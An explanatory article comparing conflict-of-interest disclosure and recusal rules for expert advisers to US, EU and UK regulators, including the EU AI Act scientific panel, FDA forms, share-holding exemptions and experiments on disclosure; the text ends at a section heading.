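# Conflict-of-interest rules for expert advisers to technology regulators

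## What a conflict of interest is, and the kinds of adviser a regulator uses

Conflict-of-interest rules for expert advisers set out what private interests outside specialists must disclose to a public body before advising it, and when those interests exclude them from the work. Regulators of medicines, banks, chemicals and digital technology all take such advice. Much of it comes from advisory committees, which are standing panels of outsiders who advise a public body but do not make its decisions. The members are often scientists, doctors or engineers who also consult for a company, hold its shares or run a laboratory on its grants, and the regulator may supervise that company. In the United States the core rule is a criminal statute, while the European Commission and many other bodies rely on internal decisions and policies.

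### Conflict, bias and opinion

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway, or reasonably seem to sway, a person's advice. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguishes primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. The secondary interest is anything else the person might gain, such as money, promotion, recognition or favours for friends and students. The conflict is the set of circumstances in which the secondary interest puts the primary one at risk, and it exists whether or not the person is ever swayed. Rules concentrate on money because, according to the Academies, it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship and so easier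 to regulate fairly, though not more corrupting.

Bias is an actual slant in someone's judgment, so a shareholder may give fair advice, and bias can be strong even in a person with no stake. Financial interests still matter, according to the National Academies, because outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people who depend on a professional decision cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after it has caused harm. Many decisions are also close, with plausible reasons on several sides, and people then accept the result largely because they trust whoever made it. This last point is quite relevant to advisory committees, since regulators rarely convene them for easy questions.

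A firm scientific opinion is not a conflict either, though it can make an adviser just as predictable. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021), a person with strong views may join a committee if new evidence could still change them, and the Academies may add members who disagree. A financial conflict keeps the person off unless the Academies cannot find an available person with the needed expertise and no conflict. This difference makes sense because members with opposing opinions can balance each other, but adding someone who has bet against a company's shares is not a sensible way to balance a shareholder.

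In practice, a conflict of interest can be hard to distinguish from a point of view. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks on federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in its audit *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) of a professor who is also an official of a toxicology institute funded by chemical companies. An agency could reasonably treat that professor's perspective as an industry one. The standard US disclosure form covers only the previous year, so an older tie of this kind would not have to be listed and, if noticed, would count as a point of view.

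US practice separates the appearance of a conflict from financial conflicts, which the criminal statute covers. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains that, at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an "appearance issue" arises when, for example, a member has a close relationship with a company before the committee. An agency can let such a member take part through an appearance authorisation, under separate legal authority from the waiver it would need for a financial conflict. The European Commission's *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) instead uses a single definition, which covers any interest that may compromise an adviser's independence or that people may reasonably perceive as doing so. The National Academies objected to the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts because it implies that no conflict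 exists until somebody yields to temptation. That objection is sound, but it does not really apply to the US distinction, which depends on whether the adviser has a disqualifying financial stake.

### Why regulators look outside, and why the outsiders have ties

No agency can keep a leading specialist on staff for every question. The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, which discuss and often vote on matters such as an application to sell a new cancer drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Across the federal government, GAO counted roughly 950 committees with 62,000 members in 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on two of them when it revised its limit for arsenic in drinking water in 2001.

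Experts often form ties to companies through the same work that gives them their expertise. Those who know a new drug or device best have often tested it, and its maker has often paid for the tests. The National Academies called relationships with industry widespread in medicine and credited them with important benefits, above all in developing new tests and treatments. In 1962, Congress created a category of temporary official with looser conflict rules than ordinary staff, because existing law had made it hard to hire experts for occasional service. Public funding creates a similar problem. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that for some committees they would struggle to find qualified people who did not already hold grants from the agency they would be advising.

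### The capacities in which a person can advise

A personal-capacity member sits on a committee for their own expertise and must give an independent judgment. An industry representative sits on the committee to speak openly for an industry. The charters of the FDA's two committees on opioid drugs provide for 11 voting members, and each committee may add one non-voting industry member whom the conflict rules do not cover. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove such industry members where the law allowed. A guest speaker presents research at a meeting but does not join the committee. The FDA checks guest speakers for financial conflicts and appearance issues under its own policies, but GAO found that it had not published how it decides.

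Some advisers serve a president, minister or head of agency individually and may not belong to a committee. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that how far ethics rules apply to presidential advisers generally depends on how the government classifies the relationship. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a temporary official and remained a partner in his investment firm. This arrangement led to a dispute with members of Congress over how many days he had worked.

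### The American labels

US law has separate rules for advisory committees and their members. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the committees. Congress passed it because committees were multiplying without much oversight and it thought special interests had too much influence over officials. An agency must file a charter for each committee, open most meetings to the public, keep minutes and send a designated federal official to every meeting. A charter generally lapses after two years unless renewed. The membership must be fairly balanced in its points of view. The current regulation, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), requires the head of the agency to ensure that members' interests are reviewed against the ethics rules.

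The Act applies only to groups that give collective advice. It does not cover a meeting with one expert, a roundtable at which each person speaks individually, or a small group that neither meets regularly nor makes joint recommendations. It also exempts committees of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Officials can therefore lawfully get expert opinion with less procedure. The FDA now also holds what it calls expert panels, and its officials told GAO that these differ from advisory committees and that the Act does not apply to them.

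The rules that apply to a member depend on the type of appointment. A special government employee is a temporary official or adviser, paid or unpaid, whom the government takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which supervises ethics rules in the executive branch, a day counts if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial work, and the person's status depends on how many days the government expects the service to take (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). The limit matters because special government employees, unlike regular staff, can draw a private salary for time spent working for the government.

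Most federal conflict rules still apply to these temporary officials. The criminal statute forbids them to take part in a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. A particular matter is a deliberation, decision or action that focuses on the interests of specific people or of an identifiable class of people. A representative, by contrast, states the views of an industry, a union or an environmental group, and listeners should expect that bias. Because representatives do not serve the government, the statute does not apply to them and the agency has no duty to check them for conflicts.

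### The Commission's labels

The European Commission sorts members of its expert groups, the EU counterpart of advisory committees, into five types. It adopted the scheme in 2016, during an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman later found the new rules largely in line with her suggestions.

| Type | Who sits | Declaration of interests |
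|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest | Required and published |
| B | Individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share | None |
| C | Organisations, including companies, associations, trade unions and universities | None |
| D | Authorities of the member states | None |
| E | Other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations | None |

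The European Commission says it exempts Types B and C because they need not act independently and they represent an interest that everyone can see. They must instead appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Experts who come for a single topic file no form, but those invited as independent must tell the Commission before the meeting about any interest that could compromise them.

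### Same employer, same shares

Suppose two engineers work for the same medical device maker and own the same number of its shares. An agency appoints one to a committee as an expert and the other as an industry representative, then asks the committee about a safety standard that would apply to every maker of such devices.

The first engineer fills in a confidential form that lists her sources of income and her assets, without amounts. Her job might not disqualify her, because committee members have an exemption for interests that arise from outside employment if the matter affects the employer only as one of a class, as an industry-wide standard normally would. But GAO pointed out that this exemption does not cover stock in the employer, so she needs a waiver or must stay out of the matter unless another exemption applies. None of these rules apply to the second engineer, who has the same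 financial interest in the standard and can join in the committee's recommendations.

The argument for treating the representative differently is that his label tells listeners how to weigh what he says. The label works reasonably well for his employer's interest but much less well for his own, since a listener who knows that he speaks for device makers does not know that he owns shares, or that he might hold a patent on one of the competing designs. GAO wanted agencies to ask representatives whether holdings, patents or anything else gave reason to question their participation, and to give them ethics training. *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Nazzaro, 2008), GAO's follow-up testimony to Congress, reports that neither OGE nor the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal committees, acted on the idea. OGE replied that it had no power to set rules of conduct for people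 who are not executive branch employees.

The FDA limits the damage by denying the representative a vote. The European Commission's groups lack that protection, because company members vote when a group fails to reach consensus. The same person can also move from one category to the other. If officials find an applicant for a Type A seat too conflicted to act independently, one remedy is for the Commission to appoint the applicant as a Type B member instead, after consulting the stakeholders concerned. The applicant keeps any shares and gives up only the claim to independence.

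### Agencies that used the wrong label

An agency can avoid conflict checks by labeling its committee members representatives. In November 2002, OGE staff reported that four of the seven agencies they had examined gave that label to all or almost all of their committee members. The staff suspected that the agencies may have done so deliberately, to spare members the disclosure forms. The four were the Small Business Administration, the Commission on Civil Rights and the departments of Energy and the Interior.

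GAO examined nine departments and agencies and reported in 2004 that Agriculture, Energy and Interior appointed members as representatives even on committees that were clearly meant to give independent advice. The charter of Agriculture's committee on microbiological criteria for foods called for impartial scientific advice, and Energy used its biological and environmental research committee for independent scientific advice. At the first meeting of Interior's earthquake committee, in 2001, members asked whom they were speaking for and were told they were advising on behalf of the government. Some members of such committees "represented" a field such as biology or toxicology, which meant that the agency had picked them as experts. The three departments had 30 more scientific and technical committees, with about 750 members. Other agencies appointed special government employees for very similar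 work, so the subject matter did not require the use of representatives. GAO found that nobody had checked the members for conflicts of interest, but it did not judge whether any individual had one.

GAO and OGE disagreed about the cause. GAO partly blamed OGE's 1982 guidance, which allowed a representative to speak for almost any recognisable group, occasionally even the general public. OGE thought the guidance was clear enough and said agencies were disregarding it. Later events favour OGE's explanation. It issued clearer guidance in 2004 and 2005, but Nazzaro testified that the practice continued at all three departments through 2007. One department had largely switched its scientific committees to special government employees, then set up two new committees with doubtful representative appointments. Another still appointed mainly representatives, and for some committees it named the committee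 itself as the body they represented.

Across the government, the share of members labelled representatives fell only from just over 17 per cent to about 16 per cent between 2005 and 2007, while the share labelled special government employees rose from about 28 to 32 per cent. The rest were mostly regular officials, ex officio members and grant reviewers. GSA's official in charge told Nazzaro's team that he could not tell whether the problem was fixed, and that agencies could ignore the guidance because "it is not in the law". The current regulation does require each charter to state members' expected designations, so agencies must at least choose the label in public.

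### Advice to a regulator and advice to political leaders

An FDA committee advises a regulator, often about one company's product. A presidential advisory committee advises the President, sometimes on subjects as broad as national technology policy. The Commission's expert groups do both kinds of work, helping to prepare new laws and apply existing ones. The distinction matters in the United States because the criminal statute covers only particular matters, such as a panel's vote on a single drug. A council may discuss broad strategy for a whole meeting without taking up a particular matter, and a member with large holdings in the industry can then speak without a waiver. Special government employees on such bodies generally still have to file the form.

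For advisers covered by the conflict rules, most systems follow the same basic steps. The adviser declares interests, and officials assess them. If the officials find a conflict, they exclude the adviser from the matter or grant a waiver. Appointment comes next, sometimes followed by removal, and courts, auditors or ombudsmen may later review any of these steps. The order can vary. The Commission asks for the declaration with the application, while the FDA asks for a report before committee meetings, long after it has appointed its standing members. In 2004 GAO found that NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected declaration forms only after deciding whom to appoint.

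## What advisers must declare, and who sees it

Officials learn about most conflicts from the declaration of interests, a form on which an adviser lists the jobs, payments, shares, grants and family ties that bear on the advisory work. The form varies between bodies. A professor who consults for a company and owns its shares might have to name that company on a public website if she advises a body in Brussels or London. If she advised the FDA in Washington, she would tell the agency the value of her shares and how much the company pays her, but the public would normally see neither figure.

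### The form for the EU's AI panel

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Panel members may not be employed by, or under contract to, a provider, meaning a company or body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) came with an eight-part declaration, and applicants who left it incomplete faced rejection.

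Half of the questions cover the past five years. Applicants list their employers, consulting clients, legal representation and unpaid posts in any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. They also list any part they took in such an organisation's internal decisions, and any scientific advisory body on which they had a vote. The question on research support covers support for the applicant or their research institution, including money, rents, fellowships and non-monetary support. That wording seems broad enough to include free computing time or early access to a model.

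Applicants must also report public positions from the past five years. These include expert opinions or testimony given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and any post in which the applicant represented an interest or defended an opinion in the field. The Commission collects opinions and conflicts of interest on the same form and leaves officials to distinguish them, whereas the US National Academies treat the two separately.

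For investments, the Commission asks only about current holdings. Applicants declare any holding in one company that is worth more than 10,000 euros or carries at least 5 per cent of the votes. They also declare patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect. Interests of a spouse, registered partner, child or parent must be declared if they could seem to undermine the applicant's independence, as must anything else that could. Under the guidance, a "yes" does not disqualify an applicant, because officials decide afterwards whether the interest amounts to a conflict.

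The form has no column for amounts, so a paid lecture and a large consulting contract can look similar unless the applicant chooses to describe them fully. The threshold for shares applies to each company separately, so someone with 9,000 euros in each of ten AI companies can answer "no". Someone who sold a large holding the week before applying can too. The catch-all question might reveal either case, but only if the applicant thinks the shares are relevant.

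### Two confidential forms at the FDA

FDA advisers file both OGE Form 450, the standard confidential report for the US executive branch, and the FDA's own Form 3410, which covers a single meeting.

FDA's *Instructions for Completing Form OGE 450* (2026) tell advisers to list their assets and sources of income over the past 12 months, without amounts. Advisers must also list a spouse's assets and sources of income, and the assets of dependent children. They report debts above $10,000, except student loans, mortgages and bank loans on ordinary terms. They also list outside positions and any continuing arrangement with a former employer, such as a pension to which the employer still contributes. Temporary advisers skip the part on gifts. According to FDA's *Special Government Employees (SGEs) Resources*, they must file this form and a questionnaire on foreign activities every year, even if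 their committee never meets.

The meeting form is more specific. In the October 2001 version of FDA's *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report for Special Government Employees*, advisers worked from a memorandum that listed the products, companies and issues on the agenda. They had to report any tie to those companies, even one that concerned a different product, and any tie to competitors. For shares, they gave the number, the current value and whether the holding made up less than 5 per cent, 5 to 15 per cent or more than 15 per cent of their net worth. For grants, they stated how much went to their institution and how much to them. An open question at the end covered things like lawsuits and gifts of research materials.

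The current form keeps the same basic plan, judging by GAO's March 2026 description. Advisers report current interests linked to the meeting's topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner, along with jobs and contracts still under negotiation. They also report speaking, writing and expert-witness work from the past 12 months. The form sets no time period for other past relationships.

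FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2024), guidance that has remained a draft since 2016, fills some of that gap. A tie that ended more than a year ago does not ordinarily raise a question about impartiality unless the adviser had a long and valuable relationship with the company or worked earlier on the product itself. The draft is stricter about employers than many academics might expect. For example, an adviser who heads a hospital division should report a company's grant to the division if it ended within the past year, even if she took no part in the research and the grant was unrelated to the product under review.

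### The UK medicines regulator's form

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines in the UK, takes advice from the Commission on Human Medicines and many supporting groups. The MHRA's *Declaration of Interests and Confidentiality Undertakings* covers interests that members hold now or held in the past 12 months. A member who had a major role in developing a medicine may have to declare that role for longer.

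Members sort their interests by who benefits. A personal interest pays the member, in cash or in kind, through consultancy, shares, fees or hospitality. A non-personal interest benefits a department or unit that the member is responsible for, such as a company grant that pays for a post. Either kind is "specific" if it relates to the product under discussion. Members of the main commission may not hold any personal interests in the drug industry, but members of its supporting groups may if they declare them.

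Under MHRA's *Code of Practice for the Commission on Human Medicines* (2022), members also declare anything that people might reasonably think could affect their impartiality. Examples include a published opinion on the product, a link to a patient pressure group and a relative who had a severe reaction to the medicine. A financial form would miss all of these. Members need not declare investment funds whose contents they cannot control, or pension rights from an earlier job. The pension exemption is odd, because a former company scientist may depend on the company's pension scheme for decades, and the US form covers some such pensions.

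Members give no sums on the British form. They name the company but not the value of the grant or the number of shares, and they refer to relatives only as "immediate family member".

### How the forms compare

The table compares the FDA's meeting form with the two European ones. The FDA entries on sums, minimum holdings and non-cash support come from the 2001 version.

| | EU AI panel | FDA meeting form | UK medicines committees |
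|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in general | Products, companies and issues at one meeting | The relevant industry |
| Look-back period | Five years for work, advisory posts, research support and public positions; current holdings only | Current ties; 12 months for speaking, writing and expert-witness work; no set period for other past ties | 12 months, sometimes longer |
| Smallest holding to declare | Above 10,000 euros, or 5% of votes | No minimum | No minimum |
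| Sums | No | Yes | No |
| Family | Spouse or registered partner, children, parents | Spouse, dependent children | Partner, and relatives in the same household |
| Non-cash support | Research support in kind | Travel; gifts of research materials | Payment in kind, travel, hospitality |
| Updating | Before appointment and after any change | Before each meeting | Yearly, after any change, and at each meeting |
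| Checking | Officials look at public information | Officials rely on the adviser | Officials act if contrary information reaches them |
| Publication | Online while the member serves | None | Online, with relatives unnamed |

The look-back period probably matters most for people who move between industry and universities. A researcher who left a company three years ago must declare that job on the EU form. She does not have to declare it on the British form unless her role was significant enough to trigger the exception. The FDA asks an open-ended question about past involvement, so whether she declared the job there would depend on how she read the question.

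The definitions of family also have gaps. The Commission's covers parents and adult children wherever they live, but a partner counts only if the couple has registered the relationship. An applicant whose unregistered partner works for an AI company could mention this only under the catch-all question. The British definition includes unregistered partners but leaves out adult children who have moved away, although the Code suggests declaring those children's interests under the heading for other matters.

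None of the three bodies expects advisers to investigate their own employers. The MHRA asks members to declare what they could reasonably be expected to know, and under the FDA's 2001 form, university staff had no duty to inquire. This is fair to a junior researcher in a huge institution, but it also means a university's largest corporate gift may go unreported because the adviser never heard of it.

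### Who checks, and who can look

FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and do not consult other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant. The AI Office, by contrast, tells applicants that it will check publicly available information, such as publications, for possible conflicts. When the MHRA learns of something that a member appears to have left out, a panel chaired by one of the agency's non-executive directors asks the member to explain within 10 working days.

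Publishing declarations lets outsiders do some of the checking. The MHRA puts members' declarations online, and its minutes record who declared an interest in each item and whether they stayed for it. An earlier MHRA review recommended a register that members update throughout the year, so that readers would not have to wait for an annual list. The Commission on Human Medicines listed its members' interests in its annual report for 2025, which still referred to the 2022 Code.

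The European Commission publishes the AI panel's declarations but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results. Anyone who knows the website can read them, but a journalist who searches for a member's name may not find them. The Commission promises to publish a declaration only while the member serves, and says it keeps applicants' data for the panel's term of office. Anyone comparing a former member's new job with an old declaration may therefore need a copy saved earlier.

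In the United States, ethics regulations require officials to withhold the reports. The law requires the FDA to disclose waivers, but the public does not learn about appearance authorisations. The FDA also asks nominees for permission to post their CVs if it selects them. This is partly because of a settlement with the campaign group Public Citizen, according to the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026). A CV shows where someone has worked, but it is a poor guide to consulting fees and does not list shares. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2024), a US consumer group, argued in testimony that the agency should at least publish its reasons for excluding members.

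Confidentiality can help a regulator collect more financial detail. The FDA asked advisers, on its meeting form, for sums that neither European body requests, and advisers may be more willing to reveal their net worth to an ethics officer than to the public. A regulator could publish names and dates and keep amounts in a confidential annex, with little loss of public scrutiny or financial detail.

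### People who speak but do not vote

Committee members hear from other people whose interests may matter just as much. GAO reviewed the transcripts of 17 FDA meetings on opioids and other pain drugs, held between June 2018 and May 2025, and found that 15 of the 22 guest speakers made a statement about their financial interests. Some had taken consulting fees from drug companies or sat on scientific advisory boards for organisations whose data the FDA had required.

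The other seven may not have been required to say anything. Guest speakers give the FDA a form before the meeting, and the agency's manual requires a public acknowledgement only when officials have found a conflict and let the person speak anyway. An FDA staff manual also allows officials to skip the certification if the topic could not create a conflict for anyone. But listeners cannot tell a speaker with no ties from one who has ties and failed to mention them. The guest form was also out of date. FDA officials had expected to publish a new one, closer to the members' form, in late 2025 but had not done so by March 2026.

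Members of the public can speak in an open session, where disclosure is voluntary. GAO found a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations. Most of those speakers said they had no related interest, but several said the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or lodging, or had asked them to come. Several of the researchers and advocates GAO interviewed said drug companies also recruit patients to speak. A patient's account of pain may be sincere, but the committee can still get a lopsided picture if the company chose which patients' travel to pay for.

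Companies bring their own experts as well. Brennan (2017), in *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC Meetings Receive Sizable Industry Payments*, reports on an Oregon Health & Science University study of 35 meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee between 2011 and 2015. Of the 38 experts who spoke for companies, 92.1 per cent had received industry payments, with a median of 35,435 dollars. For 20 of the 38, the researchers found no payment from the company they spoke for, possibly because the records covered too short a period. Everybody at the meetings knew these experts were speaking for companies, so the payments are less troubling than an undeclared tie would be in someone presented as independent.

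### Payments that arrive after the vote

A declaration made before a meeting cannot list money that nobody has yet offered. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, a 2018 investigation in *Science*, Piller looked for such money in Open Payments, a federal database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. The investigation covered doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 psychiatric, arthritis, heart and kidney drugs between 2008 and 2014, according to the extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Hidden conflicts?* (2018). The payment records ran from 2013 to 2016 (Medical Xpress, 2018).

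MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* also reported that 40 of the 107 doctors later received more than 10,000 dollars. The top earners received more than 300,000 dollars each, and 94 per cent of the group's money came from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. The totals include research support as well as personal payments. BioSpace recounted that no panel member had disclosed a conflict before the approval of Brilinta, AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug, but four of them later received company money.

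Many of these doctors would have attracted industry money anyway, because companies and the FDA both look for leading specialists. Payments from a competitor are also hard to explain as a reward for approving a rival's drug. The payments therefore should not be read as delayed bribes. The investigation does show that an adviser can reasonably expect such work to follow, and that prospect could matter even without any deal. According to BioSpace, the FDA responded that advisers must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they merely anticipate.

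The forms cover only the near future. The EU panel's members must report changes, including upcoming activities. The MHRA has departing members complete a declaration for the calendar year in which they leave. Neither rule would cover a contract signed 18 months after a member leaves. That would require either a duty to report after service or a cooling-off period, which is a set time during which a past or new tie still restricts the person.

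Piller also found that most of the top earners had received other funds from the same companies during their advisory service or in the year before it. The doctors had disclosed these funds in academic journals, but the FDA had not disclosed them. Because the FDA's forms are confidential, this does not show that the doctors concealed anything from the agency. Officials may have known about the payments and judged them harmless, or authorised the doctors to take part, without the public learning of it. Still, the finding weakens the FDA's case for ignoring outside sources, because a search of an adviser's recent publications, which the AI Office says it will do, would have found at least some of these ties.

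### Whether disclosure improves the advice

So far, officials have used the forms to find conflicts and act on them. People often also expect disclosure to make advisers behave better, or to lead listeners to correct for advisers' bias. Laboratory experiments only partly support each expectation.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

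Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about 16 dollars on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about 20 dollars, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about 24. Guessers were more sceptical after disclosure and went about 6 dollars below the advice instead of about 3, but this didn't fully make up for the 4-dollar rise in the advice. Their guesses averaged about 14, 17 and 18 dollars in the three conditions. Disclosure left guessers earning less and advisers earning more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to do so once the guessers had been warned.

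The same three researchers found further evidence for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found a partial remedy, since people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Ismayilov and Potters reported a less negative result from a separate laboratory test in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). The harm found in 2005 therefore seems to depend on the set-up and may not occur every time advisers disclose their interests.

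The most encouraging evidence concerns advisers who can choose whether to have a conflict, unlike those in the 2005 experiment. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could refuse the conflicting incentive. More of them refused it when they would have to disclose it, apparently because they disliked looking biased. This is a good argument for publishing declarations, at least for ties that a person can easily avoid, such as a paid lecture or a small shareholding. The argument is weaker for a scientist whose laboratory depends on company support.

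The 2005 experiment with a jar of coins differs greatly from a drug hearing. Committee members speak in front of colleagues who can contradict them, and the officials who receive the advice are specialists with their own data. FDA committee members also declare their interests to ethics staff, who can exclude them, rather than to listeners who must decide for themselves how much to discount the advice. The case closest to the experiment is the FDA guest speaker with a known conflict, who can acknowledge it and then give the talk as planned. The MHRA is more cautious with invited experts. They declare their interests, present information and answer questions, and those with a conflict leave before the committee discusses the matter and votes.

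## Deciding which interests bar an adviser, and how recusal works

Once an adviser has declared her interests, officials decide whether any of them should keep her out of the work. In the United States, they compare each interest with the question before the committee, so the same shareholding may exclude an adviser from one question but not another. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, instead publishes a table showing which roles each kind of interest rules out.

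### The American test

The criminal statute behind the US rules is section 208 of title 18. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009) applies only to people who take part "personally and substantially" in a matter and know of the financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser cannot avoid the statute by leaving the decision to someone else.

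The statute counts the interests of the adviser, her spouse, her minor children and her business partners. It also counts those of any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom she is negotiating about a job. For academics the employer often matters most, because a professor who owns no shares may still have to step aside if her university stands to gain. The list omits parents, adult children and unmarried partners, whose interests matter only under a separate test for appearances.

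The statute covers only particular matters, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives examples. A regulation for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is not. The statute does not cover a proposal for broad health care reform, but it does cover regulations that carry out one section of it by limiting drug prices, because they focus on drug companies. The statute could therefore apply to some parts of a committee meeting and not others, depending on how narrow the discussion is.

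The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the gain or loss, even one that would come years later. It is not direct if it depends on speculative events or comes only through the general economy. An effect is predictable if it is a real possibility, however small the sum.

The regulation gives two examples involving a university researcher on an advisory committee. In the first, the committee is reviewing a heart device made by the fictional Alpha Medical, which also has a contract with the researcher's university for help developing a dialysis device. The researcher may take part because nothing suggests that the committee's view of the heart device will affect the dialysis contract. In the second, the committee is reviewing the dialysis device, and the researcher may not take part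 because the contract obliges the university to do more testing in response to the committee's concerns. The rule doesn't cover every interest that might raise suspicion. The university may hope for another contract from Alpha, and its researcher may prefer not to annoy the company, but that hope is too speculative to count.

### Which shareholdings are small enough

OGE, the federal ethics office, can exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. The exemption covers up to $15,000 of shares in a company that is a party to the matter, such as the maker of a drug under review. OGE raised this limit from $5,000 in a rule published in the Federal Register (2002). The limit applies to the combined holdings of the adviser, spouse and minor children in all the companies affected. It rises to $25,000 if the adviser also holds shares in affected companies that are not parties, such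 as competitors. If the matter is a general rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all the companies affected.

Suppose a cardiologist on an FDA committee owns shares in Alder, a fictional listed company that makes pacemakers, and has no other ties. If the committee is reviewing Alder's new pacemaker, she may take part with $12,000 of shares but not with $18,000. If it is advising on a testing standard for all pacemakers, this is still a particular matter, because the makers are an identifiable class, but a higher limit applies, so she may take part with $18,000.

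| Family's shares in Alder | Review of Alder's pacemaker | Review of a competitor's pacemaker | Standard for all pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | May take part | May take part | May take part |
| $18,000 | Must stay out | May take part | May take part |
| $30,000 | Must stay out | Must stay out | Must stay out |

Where the table shows she must stay out, she could still take part if she obtained a waiver or sold enough shares to get under the limit. Splitting the investment among several pacemaker makers would help only if her total holdings in them stayed within $50,000. With $20,000 in each of three, she would be under the limit for each company but over the total limit, and would have to stay out of the work on the standard.

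Fixed limits are easy to apply, but they are based on the size of a holding, not on what the adviser stands to gain. The exemption covers a $14,000 stake in a small company that could triple in value if the FDA approves the company's only product, but not a $16,000 stake in a giant company that the decision would barely affect. An adviser can also exceed the limit without buying anything. In one of the regulation's examples, an official's shares rise from under $15,000 to $17,500 while he is monitoring the company's contract, and he must stop that work, seek a waiver or sell the excess.

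The exemption covers company shares only if they are publicly traded. It does not cover a $500 stake in a private start-up, or stock options, which are not in the regulation's definition of a security. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value. Funds that concentrate on one industry are exempt up to a combined $50,000, so an official with $35,000 in one health fund whose spouse has $40,000 in another cannot use that exemption for a matter affecting companies in both.

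### When the decision affects the whole industry

Many advisory committee members could not work on general rules without the exemption for outside employment in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014). The exemption covers matters that affect the member's employer only as one of a class. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* adds that the member must be an employee of the company, so a consultant whose fees depend on the outcome may have to leave a discussion that a full-time employee can stay for.

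The regulation gives the example of a chemist at a large drug company who sits on a committee recommending standards for trials of AIDS vaccines. The company is developing such a vaccine, but the chemist may take part because the standards would affect every developer in the same way. In another example, a university employee may not help evaluate the university's performance under a cancer research grant, because the evaluation concerns one institution.

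This exemption makes most sense when companies in an industry want different things, because an employee of one company then gains little by favouring the industry as a whole. The case for it is weaker when they all want the same thing. For example, every vaccine developer might prefer cheaper trials, and the chemist's employer would benefit from a lax standard even if its competitors benefited equally.

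The exemption is also harder to use in a concentrated industry. In a related example, a grant programme for jet propulsion research is formally open to all universities, but only two or three have the equipment to do the work. The programme therefore has a distinct effect on those few, and an official on leave from one of them may not help to design it. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that in practice applied to three companies might not count as affecting the employer only as part of a class.

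### The separate test for appearances

An adviser can pass the section 208 test and still have an obvious tie to one of the parties. For example, a Justice Department lawyer's wife might work for a company that the department is suing. If her salary and job do not depend on the case and she owns no shares in the company, the lawyer has no disqualifying financial interest, but many people would still wonder whether he could be impartial.

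For such cases, the ethics regulations contain an appearance test, in section 2635.502 of title 5 of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The test mainly covers matters that involve specific parties, such as an application, a contract or an investigation. The adviser must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. The regulations apply the same reasonable-person standard to the appearance of misconduct in general, so an ill-informed complaint is not enough to establish that appearance.

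The test covers the financial interests of people in the adviser's household, including unmarried partners. It also covers cases in which someone with a "covered relationship" to her is a party or represents a party. That category includes close relatives, people she does business with, and the employers of her spouse, parents and dependent children. It also includes any organisation that she worked for, advised as a consultant or served as a director within the past year. Officials may also consider other circumstances that could raise a question, such as an old friendship or a bitter public quarrel.

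If there is a real doubt about impartiality, the adviser cannot take part unless the agency grants an appearance authorisation. Officials weigh the government's need for her against the doubt. They consider how close the relationship is, how important her role is, how sensitive the matter is and how easily someone else could do the work. Exempt shares do not need a separate authorisation, so the cardiologist with $12,000 of Alder shares could take part without one.

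### The European Medicines Agency's table

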